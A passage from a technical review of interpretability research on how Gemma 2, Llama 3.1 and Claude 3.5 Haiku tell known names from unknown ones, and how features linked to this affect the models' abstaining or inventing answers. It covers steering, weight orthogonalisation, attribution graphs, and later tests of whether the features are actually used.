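For all four types of name in Gemma 2 2B, the scores of the best features rise through the early layers, peak around layer 9 and then level off. The highest minimum score also rises towards the middle layers. Ferrando and colleagues conclude that early layers contain weaker features that work for particular types, and middle layers contain stronger ones that work for all of them. This fits the older account of recall, in which early layers are still assembling the name and adding what the weights associate with it. Ferrando and colleagues saw the same pattern in Gemma 2 9B and, using the Llama Scope SAEs, in Llama 3.1 8B.

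Ferrando and colleagues steered Gemma 2 2B with two features, which Che and Li (2026) identify in *Does the Model Use the Feature?* as number 7957 at layer 13, for known names, and number 11898 at layer 15, for unknown names. The known-name feature fires on "Michael Jordan", "San Francisco" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine". The unknown-name feature fires on "Michael Joordan", "Anthon" (as the name of a city) and "Turquoise Submarine". Ferrando and colleagues also tested both features on sentences written by a language model, some about companies, landmarks and scientists and others about made-up things such as "Quixium alloy", and concluded that the features are highly general. The separation scores are better evidence than these individual examples because they come from thousands of names.

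### New songs and predictable tokens

As a further check, Ferrando and colleagues tested the features on 283 songs released after the models' knowledge cutoff, which they give as August 2024. The models should not know these songs, so the unknown-name feature should fire on them and the known-name feature should not. They also ran the models on ordinary web text to see how often each feature fires and whether it only tracks how predictable a token is.

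| Model | Feature | Layer | Fires on new songs | Fires on web tokens | Correlation with token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Known-name | 13 | 6% | 0.6% | 0.067 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Unknown-name | 15 | 53% | 0.5% | 0.000 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Known-name | 22 | 22% | 0.9% | 0.062 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Unknown-name | 21 | 55% | 0.9% | 0.009 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Known-name | 13 | 13.4% | 0.2% | 0.003 |
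| Llama 3.1 8B | Unknown-name | 15 | 76% | 2.6% | 0.047 |

The song results are in the expected direction in all three models, but the unknown-name feature misses nearly half of the songs in both Gemma models. In Gemma 2 2B, at least 41 per cent of the songs activate neither feature. The inactivity of one feature is therefore weak evidence about whether the other will activate, and the two are not opposite ends of one scale. Some of the misses may not be errors, because new songs often reuse old titles or everyday phrases, and Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that some of these titles may occur in the training data.

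Ferrando and colleagues used web text to test whether the features merely respond to how predictable a token is. The tokens of a famous name tend to be easy to predict ("Jordan" after "Michael", for example) and those of an obscure name hard. A feature that fires on predictable tokens might therefore look like a known-name feature, and one that fires on surprising tokens like an unknown-name feature. The researchers compared each feature's activation with the probability the model had assigned to the token. They found only negligible correlations and rejected this explanation.

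The correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because a feature that is inactive on more than 99 per cent of tokens can hardly correlate strongly with anything. If we treat the known-name feature in Gemma 2 2B as either on or off, a correlation of 0.067 means that the tokens on which it fires are almost 0.9 standard deviations more predictable than the rest, which is a substantial difference. By the same calculation, the difference for Llama's known-name feature is less than 0.1 standard deviations. The correlations for the unknown-name features are zero or slightly positive, whereas the rival explanation predicts negative ones.

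Predictability can't explain the whole set of features, but it may explain part of what the known-name feature responds to in the Gemma models. A feature that detected familiar names would also tend to fire on predictable tokens, so even the large difference in Gemma 2 2B does not show whether the feature detects familiarity or predictability. Comparing known and unknown names whose last tokens are equally predictable would be more informative.

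### Steering the chat model

Ferrando and colleagues found the features in base models, then used the chat versions for the next experiments. Google and Meta had trained these versions to decline some questions that the models cannot answer. Ferrando and colleagues turned their prompts into questions, such as "Who directed the movie 12 Angry Men?", and checked the answers for stock abstention phrases, such as a statement that the model has no access to real-time information. They asked 100 questions about unknown names that they had not used in the search for features.

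They steered at the entity token and at the tokens that mark the end of the user's message. They used a strength of 400 to 550, which makes the added vector about twice as long as the hidden state. If the two vectors are at right angles, the added one accounts for 80 per cent of the squared length of their sum.

Without steering, Gemma 2 2B declined to answer some questions about each of the four types of name. Steering with the unknown-name feature raised abstention to almost 100 per cent for all four. The unmodified model correctly gave the birthplace of a famous player, LeBron James, as Akron, Ohio, but the steered model replied that it could not provide personal details like birthplaces. Steering with the known-name feature reduced abstention only slightly. In one case, the model had declined to say when the made-up player Wilson Brown was born, but after steering it invented an answer,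 describing a professional baseball player born on 1 August 1994.

As a control, Ferrando and colleagues steered with ten random features at the same layer and strength and averaged the results. Random features are a fairly weak control, though. Steering with a feature that fires on names but has nothing to do with recognition would have been a better test of whether the meaning of the unknown-name feature matters.

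The strength of steering is a bigger concern. Ferrando and colleagues list Gemma 2 2B's answers to a question about where Leo Barnhorst, an unknown player, was born, at thirteen strengths from 0 to 1,200, apparently using the unknown-name feature. At 0 and 100, the model said he was born in Germany. At 200, 300 and 400, it declined to answer or said it could not find the player. At 500, within the range chosen for the main experiment, it called Barnhorst a professional soccer player. It declined again at 600, asked for the correct spelling at 700, and began to discuss a "Leo Barnhart" from 800 to 1,000. Its answers at the two highest strengths were partly garbled.

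One question is not enough to establish a pattern, but the effect evidently does not always grow steadily with the strength. The example also suggests that the model begins to abstain only when the added vector is about as long as the hidden state. Che and Li later found very little effect at the values the feature reaches on ordinary prompts.

Results in the other two models were similar but weaker. Llama 3.1 8B declined most questions about unknown names without steering, so Ferrando and colleagues also asked it about known ones. Steering with the unknown-name feature raised its abstention rate, but steering with the known-name feature did not lower it. In all three models, it was easier to make the model decline than to make it answer.

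Features from a base model affect abstention even though this behaviour comes largely from chat training. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that chat training repurposed the base model's existing mechanism for recognising names. The results are consistent with this, but they do not show how much the model uses the connection between recognising names and abstaining without steering. Detecting an unknown name also does not guarantee abstention. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes a direction that perfectly detects invented names but pushes the output towards fabrication.

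### Removing the direction from the weights

Ferrando and colleagues also tested what happens when the model cannot use the unknown-name direction. They did this with weight orthogonalisation, which changes the model permanently instead of editing its hidden states during a run. Every attention and MLP block has a matrix whose rows are vectors that the block can add to the hidden state. In an MLP, each row is the fixed vector belonging to one neuron. Orthogonalisation replaces each row w with

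w_new = w − (w · d)d

where d is the feature's decoder direction, with length 1. For example, if d = (0.6, 0.8) and w = (2, 1), the dot product is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. The new row is (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to d. After the same change to every matrix that writes to the hidden state, no part of the model can add anything along d.

Gemma 2 2B then declined far fewer questions about unknown names, and abstention also fell in Llama 3.1 8B. This is better evidence that the model normally depends on the direction than the steering results are, because it involves no oversized vector. Ferrando and colleagues concluded that the direction is crucial to abstention.

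However, the edit removes more than the feature's activity on unknown names. It applies at every token and in every layer, even where the feature is inactive. It also removes components along d that are negative or too weak to pass the feature's threshold, as well as part of every other feature whose decoder direction overlaps with d. Abstention might depend on any of these. Orthogonalising the weights against a few random directions would have shown how much abstention falls when the model loses an arbitrary direction, but the random features in this experiment served only as controls for steering.

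### How the features might interfere with recall

To explain these effects, Ferrando and colleagues examined the attention heads that carry attributes from the entity token to the end of the prompt. In Gemma 2 2B, they focused on two heads that matter for all four types of name, L18H5 (head 5 in layer 18) and L20H3. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, the tokens that L18H5 promotes most include "Clippers" and "Raptors", while those that L20H3 promotes most include "NBA" and "basketball". For the song "Boombastic", both heads promote "reggae" and "Jamaican". The heads are not always accurate. For example, L18H5 promotes "Volkswagen" for the German city of Detmold.

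How much information an attention head takes from a name depends on the attention weight it gives the name's tokens. The head computes a query vector from the hidden state at the last token and a key vector from the hidden state at each token it could attend to. The dot product of the query and a token's key gives that token's attention score, and the head converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. A direction in the hidden state at "Men" can therefore change the key at "Men" and how much of the film's information reaches "by". The film's attributes could remain in the hidden state at "Men" without reaching the answer.

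Both heads pay more attention to the entity token when the name is known. Ferrando and colleagues proposed that the two features help cause this difference through the keys, and tested this by steering only at the entity token. The unknown-name feature reduced attention to the name, even for known names, and the known-name feature increased it for unknown names. The effect was strongest in the heads that extract attributes.

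They then averaged the change in attention over 100 prompts and all heads after the steered layer, and compared it with the change produced by each of ten random features. In Gemma 2 2B, the known-name feature raised attention significantly more than all ten random features did, and the unknown-name feature lowered it significantly more than nine did. The corresponding counts for Llama 3.1 8B were seven and ten. In Gemma 2 9B, the known-name feature again raised attention significantly more than all ten, but the unknown-name feature lowered it significantly more than only one. The second-best unknown-name feature in that model lowered it significantly more than nine, so the effect may depend on which of several similar features the max-min rule selects.

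These experiments make it plausible that the features can regulate how much information the heads take from a name. The evidence linking this to abstention is weaker. The attention tests used incomplete sentences, whereas the abstention tests used questions to the chat model and also steered the tokens after the question, which contain no name. The steering strengths also differed. The averaged attention results for the Gemma models come from a strength of 100, at which the chat model still answered a question about where Leo Barnhorst was born.

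The explanation also doesn't show why the model abstains. If an attention head brings over less information about a film, the model should find it harder to name the director, but it could then give a wrong answer just as easily as abstain. Something else would have to make the model say that it doesn't know. The unknown-name direction might do this itself by affecting later layers without going through attention, but Ferrando and colleagues did not separate this effect from the one through attention. They call their account of the mechanism an initial exploration.

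### Asking the model whether it knows a name

A model could have a feature for unknown names and still be unable to report that a name is unknown. Ferrando and colleagues examined this with the prompt "Are you sure you know the movie 12 Angry Men? Answer yes or no", changing the entity type and name as needed. They measured the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No".

When asked whether it knew a name, Gemma 2 2B leaned towards "Yes" even for unknown names, for which it had got every attribute wrong. Steering with the unknown-name feature made "Yes" less likely for known names, and steering with the known-name feature made it slightly more likely for unknown ones. Gemma 2 9B behaved similarly. The features therefore have some influence on the model's answers about its own knowledge, but without steering the model makes poor use of the distinction they encode.

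This weakens the case for calling the features a form of self-knowledge. Ferrando and colleagues also became more cautious. In the abstract of their first preprint, from November 2024, they wrote that models "can" have self-knowledge, but they changed this to "might" in the version published at the ICLR conference in 2025. They add that this kind of awareness may be specific to factual recall. A simpler description is that the features track whether a name is familiar. A model usually knows some facts about a familiar name, but not necessarily the one it is asked for. Because of this difference, Ferrando and colleagues also searched for a separate feature that predicts wrong answers.

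### Looking for the neurons behind recognition

An SAE can show that a model distinguishes known from unknown names without showing how the model computes the distinction. A post on the forum LessWrong, *enumerating objects a model knows using entity detection*, studied this problem in the smallest version of GPT-2. It used the SAE results only as a reason to believe that such a feature exists, and then looked for ordinary neurons that make the same distinction.

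The author found neuron 2946 in the first layer by trying a handful of names. Its activation is typically about 2 at the end of familiar two-token names, such as "Harry Potter", and close to zero for unfamiliar pairs. It misses some familiar names, and the examples on Neuronpedia suggest that it responds more strongly to American topics.

Much of the neuron's input comes from head 7 in the same layer. At the second token of a familiar pair, this head attends strongly to the first token, whereas in an unfamiliar pair it spreads its attention over roughly the last five tokens. The neuron combines the head's output with information about the second token, and fires when both suggest a familiar name. For "Harry Potter", the head at "Potter" attends to "Harry", which often begins a name, and the neuron receives strong input from both tokens.

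The author then used this account to list the pairs that the model recognises, without running the model on any text. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, which makes about 2.5 billion ordered pairs. The author first calculated from the weights how strongly head 7 would attend from each second token to each first token, and kept only the pairs with a score far above average, which left about a million. The author then estimated the input that each of these pairs gives to neuron 2946 and kept those whose input was above a threshold.

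The list includes "Wall Street", "Hong Kong", "Elizabeth Warren" and "Final Fantasy", and the author estimates that at least half of the pairs are real. Many of the errors combine parts of real names, such as "Marshall Kong" and "Capitol dioxide". For a famous surname, the method tends to return about five first names. The author suggests that first names give the neuron strong input because they occur in so many familiar names, and that head 7 cannot always match them to the right surname because its weights are too limited to store a precise list of pairs.

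Recovering so many real names from a few starting examples is good evidence that the account captures part of how GPT-2 recognises pairs, though there may be other ways to obtain such a list. In the comments, a reader proposed finding the known-name direction with a probe, and the author agreed that one could run the model on all 2.5 billion pairs and apply the probe. The main advantage of working from the weights is speed.

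The link to the features in Gemma 2 is weaker. The list also contains "ice cream", "fossil fuels" and "mutual fund", so the neuron responds to common word pairs whether or not they name something with attributes to recall. It is in the first layer of a small model and handles two tokens, while the best features in Gemma 2 2B come from the middle layers and respond to the whole of "12 Angry Men". Later layers may refine an early signal like this into one that is closer to tracking whether the model knows any facts about a name, but the post leaves this for future work.

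## Known-answer features in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The attention experiments on Gemma 2 did not explain why a chat model says it doesn't know a name instead of guessing. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. They found features that make the model decline to answer and seem active by default. Other features, for familiar names and answerable questions, suppress them. If the default features are suppressed when the model recognises a name but lacks the requested fact, the model may invent an answer.

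### A dictionary that imitates the MLPs

To trace how features lead to one another, Anthropic trained a cross-layer transcoder, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe and test. As in an SAE, an encoder at each layer i turns the hidden state into a few active features, with activations a_i. As in other transcoders, the decoder predicts MLP outputs, but each feature can write to its own layer and all later ones. The predicted MLP output at layer i therefore adds up contributions from every layer so far:

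m̂_i = a_1 W_1→i + a_2 W_2→i + … + a_i W_i→i

Here W_1→i holds the vectors that layer 1's features write to layer i. The training loss combines a squared error and a sparsity penalty, as for an SAE, but sums both over all layers.

Cross-layer transcoders, whose features write to many layers, make the results easier to follow. On a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and asks which country goes with Copenhagen, ordinary transcoders, which have one dictionary per layer, produced a seven-step path in which every feature stood for Copenhagen. The cross-layer version merged them into features in the first layer, but it may also merge steps that the model actually performs in sequence.

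The transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. Its predictions have a normalised error of 21.7 per cent, so it is a rough substitute for the real MLPs. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs of a smaller, 18-layer research model with a transcoder that had a lower error, the most probable next token stayed the same on only half of the test prompts. They had left out prompts on which the model was wrong or very confident.

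### Attribution graphs

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the transcoder's errors back in and fix the attention weights at their values from the real run. The substitute then gives exactly the same output as the model on that prompt. With attention fixed, the pre-activation of each feature is simply a sum of contributions from earlier features, from the tokens and from the errors. Feature s contributes to feature t the amount

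A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

where a_s is the activation of s, and w(s→t) is a weight that covers every direct route from s to t, including routes through attention heads. A positive contribution excites t and a negative one inhibits it.

Suppose a "can't answer" feature fires when its input exceeds 1. With an unknown name, chat-format features contribute 2 and an unknown-name feature contributes 1, so the input is 3 and the "can't answer" feature fires. With a famous name, the unknown-name feature is inactive, and a known-answer feature with an activation of 5 and a weight of −0.4 contributes −2. The input is then 0, so the "can't answer" feature does not fire.

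An attribution graph maps these contributions for one prompt, ending at a chosen output token. Even a short prompt's graph can have millions of connections, so the researchers remove the least influential parts. This typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and loses about a fifth of the explained behaviour. They then group the remaining features with related meanings by hand, which can take hours. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) automates this step with a language model, although its labels for arithmetic prompts were too coarse to capture structure researchers already knew about.

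A graph describes the substitute model, which may reach the same output as Claude by different steps. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat each graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing groups of features in Claude itself.

### Michael Batkin and Michael Jordan

Haiku completed the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". The name is invented, so the answer could only be a guess. When Lindsey and colleagues asked the same question in chat format, Haiku responded with an apology and wrote that it could not find a record of a sports figure with that name.

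In the graph for the start of the apology, features related to sport promote naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features has a stronger effect. The "can't answer" features also fire when the assistant corrects a user's premise or says that it lacks information. They receive input directly from features that are active on chat prompts of all kinds, which led Lindsey and colleagues to conclude that abstention is the default. A group of "unknown name" features adds to this input. The "unknown name" features respond to the tokens of "Michael Batkin" and to a general feature for first names, so they too may be active by default whenever a name appears.

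The conclusion goes slightly beyond what the graph shows. In the worked example, the chat format alone makes the "can't answer" feature fire, but a positive contribution from the format in a real graph does not guarantee that it would be enough on its own. Measuring the features on many chat questions without names would test this more directly.

When asked about Michael Jordan, Haiku answered "Basketball", and the "can't answer" features were inactive or weaker than they were for Batkin. Tens of millions of features are inactive on any prompt, so attribution graphs normally leave them out, and the researchers had to find the relevant ones by comparing the two prompts. In the Jordan graph, features related to Jordan excite "known entity" and "known answer" features, which inhibit the "can't answer" features.

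The word "basketball" comes from other parts of the graph. One path runs from features for Jordan through features for basketball, and another runs from the word "sport" and promotes sports in general. Ameisen and colleagues found the same two paths in the 18-layer model, which gave "basketball" a probability of 65 per cent after "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". Suppressing either the Jordan features or the sport features greatly lowered the score for "basketball" but had less effect on the other group. This fits the earlier finding that separate contributions to the right answer add up. Because the answer comes from these other paths, the features that let the model answer are partly separate from those that supply the answer.

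### Andrej Karpathy

This separation could explain some invented answers. When asked to name a paper by the deep-learning researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, it said it could not confidently name one.

For Batson, the "can't answer" features were active and received input from the chat format and from two features that seem to represent unknown names. None of the "known answer" features from the Jordan prompt was active. For Karpathy, several of these "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they inhibited the "can't answer" and "unknown name" features. Weak activation may be enough to suppress them. If the "known answer" activation in the worked example drops from 5 to 2.5,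 its contribution is −1 and the total input is 1, which still does not exceed the threshold.

The label "known answer" overstates what these features show, since some of them fire when the answer is wrong. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model may be guessing plausibly at what it knows, based on how familiar the name is. The wrong title doesn't prove that Haiku had stored no paper by Karpathy, because it may have failed to retrieve one. In either case, recognising the name seems to have removed Haiku's tendency to abstain but not supplied a correct title.

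### Changing the features

The table lists the main interventions on these four prompts. Most come from Lindsey and colleagues. The second comes from Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers.

| Question | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | Activate "known answer" and "known entity" | Names a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess |
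| Batkin's sport | Suppress "unknown name" or "can't answer" | Says, quite consistently, that Batkin plays chess |
| Jordan's sport | Suppress "known answer" | Sometimes replies with a word such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| Jordan's sport | Activate "unknown name" | Does not abstain |
| A paper by Batson | Activate "known answer" | "Can't answer" and "unknown name" weaken, and the model invents an answer |
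| A paper by Karpathy | Suppress "known answer" and "known entity" | "Can't answer" and "unknown name" strengthen, and the model eventually abstains |

The Karpathy result is the most useful for explaining invented answers, because the model made that mistake without any intervention. Together with the Batson result, it shows that the same kind of feature can switch the model from abstaining to inventing a paper, or the reverse.

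The researchers were surprised when they failed to make Haiku abstain about Jordan, but this need not contradict the circuit. In the worked example, restoring the unknown-name contribution of 1 on the famous-name prompt raises the "can't answer" feature's input only from 0 to 1, so that feature stays inactive while the "known answer" feature is active. However, if "unknown name" features have so little influence once the model recognises a name, they are less important to the explanation than the Batkin graph suggests.

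A more general weakness is that the changes had to be large compared with the features' activations on the original prompts. Lindsey and colleagues take this as a sign that they found only part of the mechanism. Part of the reason may be that the transcoder misses some of the relevant signal, so its features have to be changed more to make up for what is missing. Large changes may also have effects that ordinary activations do not, as Che and Li found for the unknown-name feature in Gemma 2.

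The choice of layers also favours positive results. Ameisen and colleagues usually tried an intervention over several ranges of layers and reported the range with the largest effect. Within that range, their procedure holds the MLP outputs fixed apart from the intended change, which guarantees that some of the changes in other features will match the graph. Changes in the model's answer don't have this problem, and Lindsey and colleagues regard them as the most important check.

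Ameisen and colleagues also made the same changes to the original model and the substitute. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Single links in a graph are therefore more trustworthy than long chains of links.

The published cases are good evidence that the default circuit exists in Haiku, but they do not establish what share of Haiku's abstentions or invented answers it accounts for. The detailed evidence comes from four names, whereas Ferrando and colleagues tested their features on thousands. The Haiku researchers estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from those successes.

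### Two facts in one answer

Lindsey and colleagues also used the method on the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which calls for two facts. Haiku correctly continued with "Austin". It could have recalled that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, or it could have learned the ending from a similar sentence in its training data.

In the graph, features for Dallas excite features for Texas. Separately, features for the word "capital" excite a group that promotes the names of capitals. The Texas and capital groups both excite features that promote "Austin", and both also raise the score of "Austin" directly.

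Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "Austin" features but had little effect on the group of features that promotes capitals, and Haiku named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for "capital" weakened the capital-promoting group and left the Texas features largely unchanged. Suppressing the capital-promoting group itself made the model give continuations that were not capitals. So the model represents the state and the type of answer at least partly separately.

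In a more demanding test, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the intermediate state. They ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to identify the features for California, then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is stronger evidence for the two-step account than suppression alone, because damage to the model could easily remove "Austin" but would be unlikely to produce the capital of the chosen state. They made similar swaps with places that are not US states. Some of these swaps needed larger activations to change the answer, perhaps because those places fit less naturally into a prompt about states.

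The graph also contains direct positive connections from Dallas features to "Austin" features, which bypass Texas. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that two-step recall exists alongside a shortcut. The shortcut might come from a memorised sentence or from the many texts that mention both cities, and the graph does not show which. Anthropic's summary omits the shortcut and describes the model as combining independent facts instead of repeating a memorised response.

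This connection may not even be direct. In the Copenhagen example, ordinary transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark repeatedly strengthening each other, but the cross-layer graph did not show this pattern. The apparently direct connection from Dallas could likewise hide intermediate steps. In a 2026 post cited by *Circuit-Diff* (2026), Georg Lange and colleagues argue that training cross-layer transcoders encourages unfaithful circuits, which reproduce the model's output through steps the model does not take. The California swap shows that changing the state can change the answer, whether or not the graph is right about the shortcut, but it does not show how much of the original "Austin" came through Texas.

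The example also reveals little about how the model stores either fact. The graph shows a path from Texas and "capital" to "Austin", but it represents recalling the capital as a weighted connection between groups of features. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that other work has examined single steps of recall in more depth.

### Does this conflict with the attention account?

In Gemma 2, Ferrando and colleagues found that steering with the unknown-name feature reduces how much attention heads attend to a name. The account of Haiku doesn't report this effect, but that isn't evidence against it, because attribution graphs take the attention weights from the real run as given. They show what a head carries from "Jordan" to the end of the prompt, but not why it attended to "Jordan". Ameisen and colleagues call this a significant limitation and report many prompts for which it makes the graphs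 almost useless. Their interventions also keep attention fixed.

The two accounts mostly explain different steps. The attention account concerns how attributes reach the answer, while a default tendency to abstain would explain why the model declines instead of guessing. They could also work together. If "known answer" features depend on information that attention heads carry from the name, reduced attention would make those features less active and leave the "can't answer" features on. Nobody has shown that this happens in either model.

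Ferrando and colleagues found it easier to make their models decline than to make them answer, whereas activating "unknown name" features in Haiku did not make it abstain about Jordan. This may be partly because the intervention on Haiku kept attention weights fixed. If "unknown name" features act partly by reducing attention to the name, as the Gemma feature seems to, fixing the weights would have prevented this effect. The models, features and intervention strengths also differed, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause.

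The Gemma and Haiku results may also disagree about defaults. If Gemma 2 2B treated every name as unknown until it recognised it, its unknown-name feature should fire on nearly all new songs, but the feature missed almost half of them. However, Ferrando and colleagues took their features from base models, whereas the default in Haiku depends on the chat format. Lindsey and colleagues also found very few features for refusing harmful requests in dictionaries they trained only on pretraining text. Features for "can't answer" may likewise be hard to find with an SAE from a base model.

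Researchers could now compare the accounts in one model. The open library *circuit-tracer* builds attribution graphs and changes features in models that have transcoders, and *Circuit-Diff* lists a cross-layer transcoder for Gemma 2 2B with 426,000 features. It would be useful to activate unknown-name features in the chat version twice, once with attention fixed and once with it free to change, and compare how often the model abstains.

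## Whether the model uses the known-name and unknown-name features

In both Gemma 2 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers changed the model's answers by setting features to values well beyond their ordinary activations. Such changes may trigger computations that play no part in the model's normal answers, so these experiments don't establish whether the model relies on the features when nobody is editing it. Che and Li examined this for the two features that Ferrando and colleagues had steered in Gemma 2 2B. Setting the features to values that occur on real questions hardly changed how often the model declined to answer, but the samples were too small to rule out a moderate effect.

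### Four claims and three tests

Che and Li separate four claims that a researcher might make about a feature. For the unknown-name feature and abstention, they come to this:

| Claim | Meaning | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Association | The feature is more active on unknown names than on known ones | Compare activations on new names |
| Control | Changing the feature changes how often the model abstains | Steer, and compare the value reached with the natural range |
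| Sufficiency | The feature's natural value on an unknown name is enough to produce abstention | Installation |
| Use | The model's abstention depends on the feature's natural value | Removal and downstream rescue |

Strong steering is evidence of control only. To test sufficiency and use, they pair a question about a known name, c₀, with a question of the same type about an unknown name, c₁. The feature has the value Z₀ on the first question and Z₁ on the second. Y(c, Z) is 1 if the model abstains on question c with the feature set to Z, and 0 if it answers. The natural difference in abstention is then

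Δ = average of [Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀)]

Installation copies the feature's value from the unknown-name question into the known-name question, and removal copies it the other way. Each score is a fraction of the natural difference:

installation = average of [Y(c₀, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀)] / Δ

removal = average of [Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(c₁, Z₀)] / Δ

An installation score of 1 means that, with the copied value, the model abstains about known names as often as it normally does about unknown ones. A removal score of 1 means that it abstains about unknown names as rarely as it normally does about known ones.

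To measure downstream rescue, the researcher first changes an earlier layer so that the model abstains less often about unknown names. The researcher then leaves that change in place, restores the feature in a later layer to its natural value, and counts how many of the lost abstentions return. If the early change removes 50 abstentions and restoring the feature brings back 13, the score is 13/50, or 0.26.

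Che and Li measure use by the larger of the removal and rescue scores, because either test alone can miss a component the model uses. If several components carry the same information, removing one may change nothing, while restoring one may be enough to bring the behaviour back. If the model needs several components together, removing one disrupts the behaviour, but restoring only one doesn't help.

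### Repeating the original results

The association held up on 800 names from the original test set. The known-name feature separated known from unknown names with an AUROC of 0.874, and the unknown-name feature did so with a modest AUROC of 0.745.

Steering with the unknown-name feature also made the model abstain more often. When the feature was applied at a strength of 400 from the entity token to the end of the prompt, the model abstained on 316 of 400 questions about unknown names (79 per cent), up from 132 (33 per cent). The abstention rate rose by between 42 and 52 percentage points for each of the four types of name.

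Ferrando and colleagues had reported almost 100 per cent abstention, and part of the gap comes from how the responses were scored. When Che and Li scored their own responses with the original method, which searches for stock phrases, abstention with steering was 92 per cent. They got the figure of 79 per cent by having a language model read each response and count it as an answer if it gave any substantive answer, even a hedged one. Its labels agreed well with those of two human annotators on a separate set of 574 responses.

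### Setting the feature to a natural value

Che and Li next changed the unknown-name feature at the entity token only, on 400 new questions about unknown names. They ran each question with the feature unchanged, near the 95th percentile of its ordinary values, and at the value the original steering reaches.

| Setting | Value of the feature | Abstentions out of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | Median 4.8, highest 31.7 | 148 (37.0%) |
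| Natural target | 15.5 | 154 (38.5%) |
| High target | 117.8 | 196 (49.0%) |

The natural target raised abstention by 1.5 points, with a 95 per cent interval from −1.2 to 4.2. With this target, the model began to abstain on 18 questions and stopped abstaining on 12. The high target, nearly four times the largest value on any unedited question, raised abstention by 12.0 points.

If anything, the natural edit exaggerated what a natural activation adds to the hidden state. The feature's encoder and decoder directions differ, so adding one unit of the decoder direction raises the feature's reading by only about 0.28. The researchers had to add about 38 units to raise the reading from 4.8 to 15.5, whereas the SAE's decoder would contribute 15.5 units for a feature firing at that level.

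The high target and the original steering both take the feature to about 118 at the entity token. On different samples of questions from the same pool, the high target raised abstention by 12 points and the original steering raised it by 46. Most of the steering effect therefore seems to come from the tokens after the name, where the added vector can hardly represent a property of the name being read.

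Perhaps no natural-sized edit at a single token could have much effect. To check, Che and Li fitted a direction for refusing in the same model, using prompts that differed only in whether they contained an instruction to answer or to refuse. Setting this direction to its average value on the refusal prompts raised refusals by 29 points on 100 new prompts. The method can evidently detect an effect, but this test was easier because the edit was at the last token of the prompt, immediately before the response.

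### Two names for the same thing

A different experiment tests whether the known-name feature helps the model recall facts. A model often answers more accurately when a question uses an entity's common name. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that accuracy correlates with both the frequency of the name used and the frequency of the entity under all its names. Two questions that differ only in the name can therefore have the same correct answer but different accuracy, such as "What genre is *Battlefield Play4Free*?" and "What genre is BFP4F?"

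On 500 such pairs, Gemma gave 56 more correct answers with the common name than with the rare one, a difference of 11.2 points. The known-name feature also had a higher value for common names. Che and Li then asked the rare-name questions again with values copied from the common-name runs at the entity token in layer 13. Copying the whole hidden state added 53 correct answers, or 10.6 points, nearly the full advantage. Copying only the feature's value gave one fewer correct answer, a change of −0.2 points with an interval from −2.0 to 1.6.

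So the hidden state at that token carries the common name's advantage, and the feature accounts for none of it. This is a hard test for a familiarity feature, though, because the hidden state for *Battlefield Play4Free* probably contains the game's genre, which a signal that the name is familiar cannot supply. At best, this signal could make attention heads take more information from the name, which would help only if the hidden state for "BFP4F" already held the answer. The result is evidence against the idea that Gemma stores the answer under the rare name and fails to retrieve it only because this feature's activation is too low. It is not direct evidence about abstention.

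### The paired test in counts

The main test of sufficiency and use covers 148 pairs of questions, each pairing a known name with an unknown one. Without any change, the model abstained on 45 known-name questions and 86 unknown-name questions, a difference of 41. Che and Li then copied the unknown-name feature's value from each unknown-name question into its known-name partner. The model began to abstain on 13 known-name questions and stopped abstaining on 8, a net increase of 5 abstentions. The copying therefore reproduced about an eighth of the original difference (5/41).

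| Feature | Test | Began to abstain | Stopped abstaining | Net change in the expected direction | Fraction of 41 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-name | Installation | 13 | 8 | 5 | 0.122 | −0.098 to 0.341 |
| Unknown-name | Removal | 8 | 11 | 3 | 0.073 | −0.122 to 0.293 |
| Known-name | Installation | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0.049 | −0.146 to 0.244 |
| Known-name | Removal | 5 | 13 | 8 | 0.195 | 0.000 to 0.390 |

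All four intervals include zero, although the one for removing the known-name feature's value only just does. The interval for installing the unknown-name feature's value reaches 0.341, or about 14 of the 41 responses. The data are therefore consistent with that feature having no effect or accounting for a third of the difference, but are hard to reconcile with it accounting for most of the difference.

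Che and Li did not run downstream rescue for either feature, so their measure of use is only a lower limit, which is 0.07 for the unknown-name feature and 0.20 for the known-name feature.

The effects are small partly because the unknown-name feature differs little between the two kinds of question. Its average value was 4.6 higher on the unknown names, which is less than one standard deviation. Steering at a strength of 400 raises it by about 113, roughly 25 times that difference.

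### Whole directions, and features that passed

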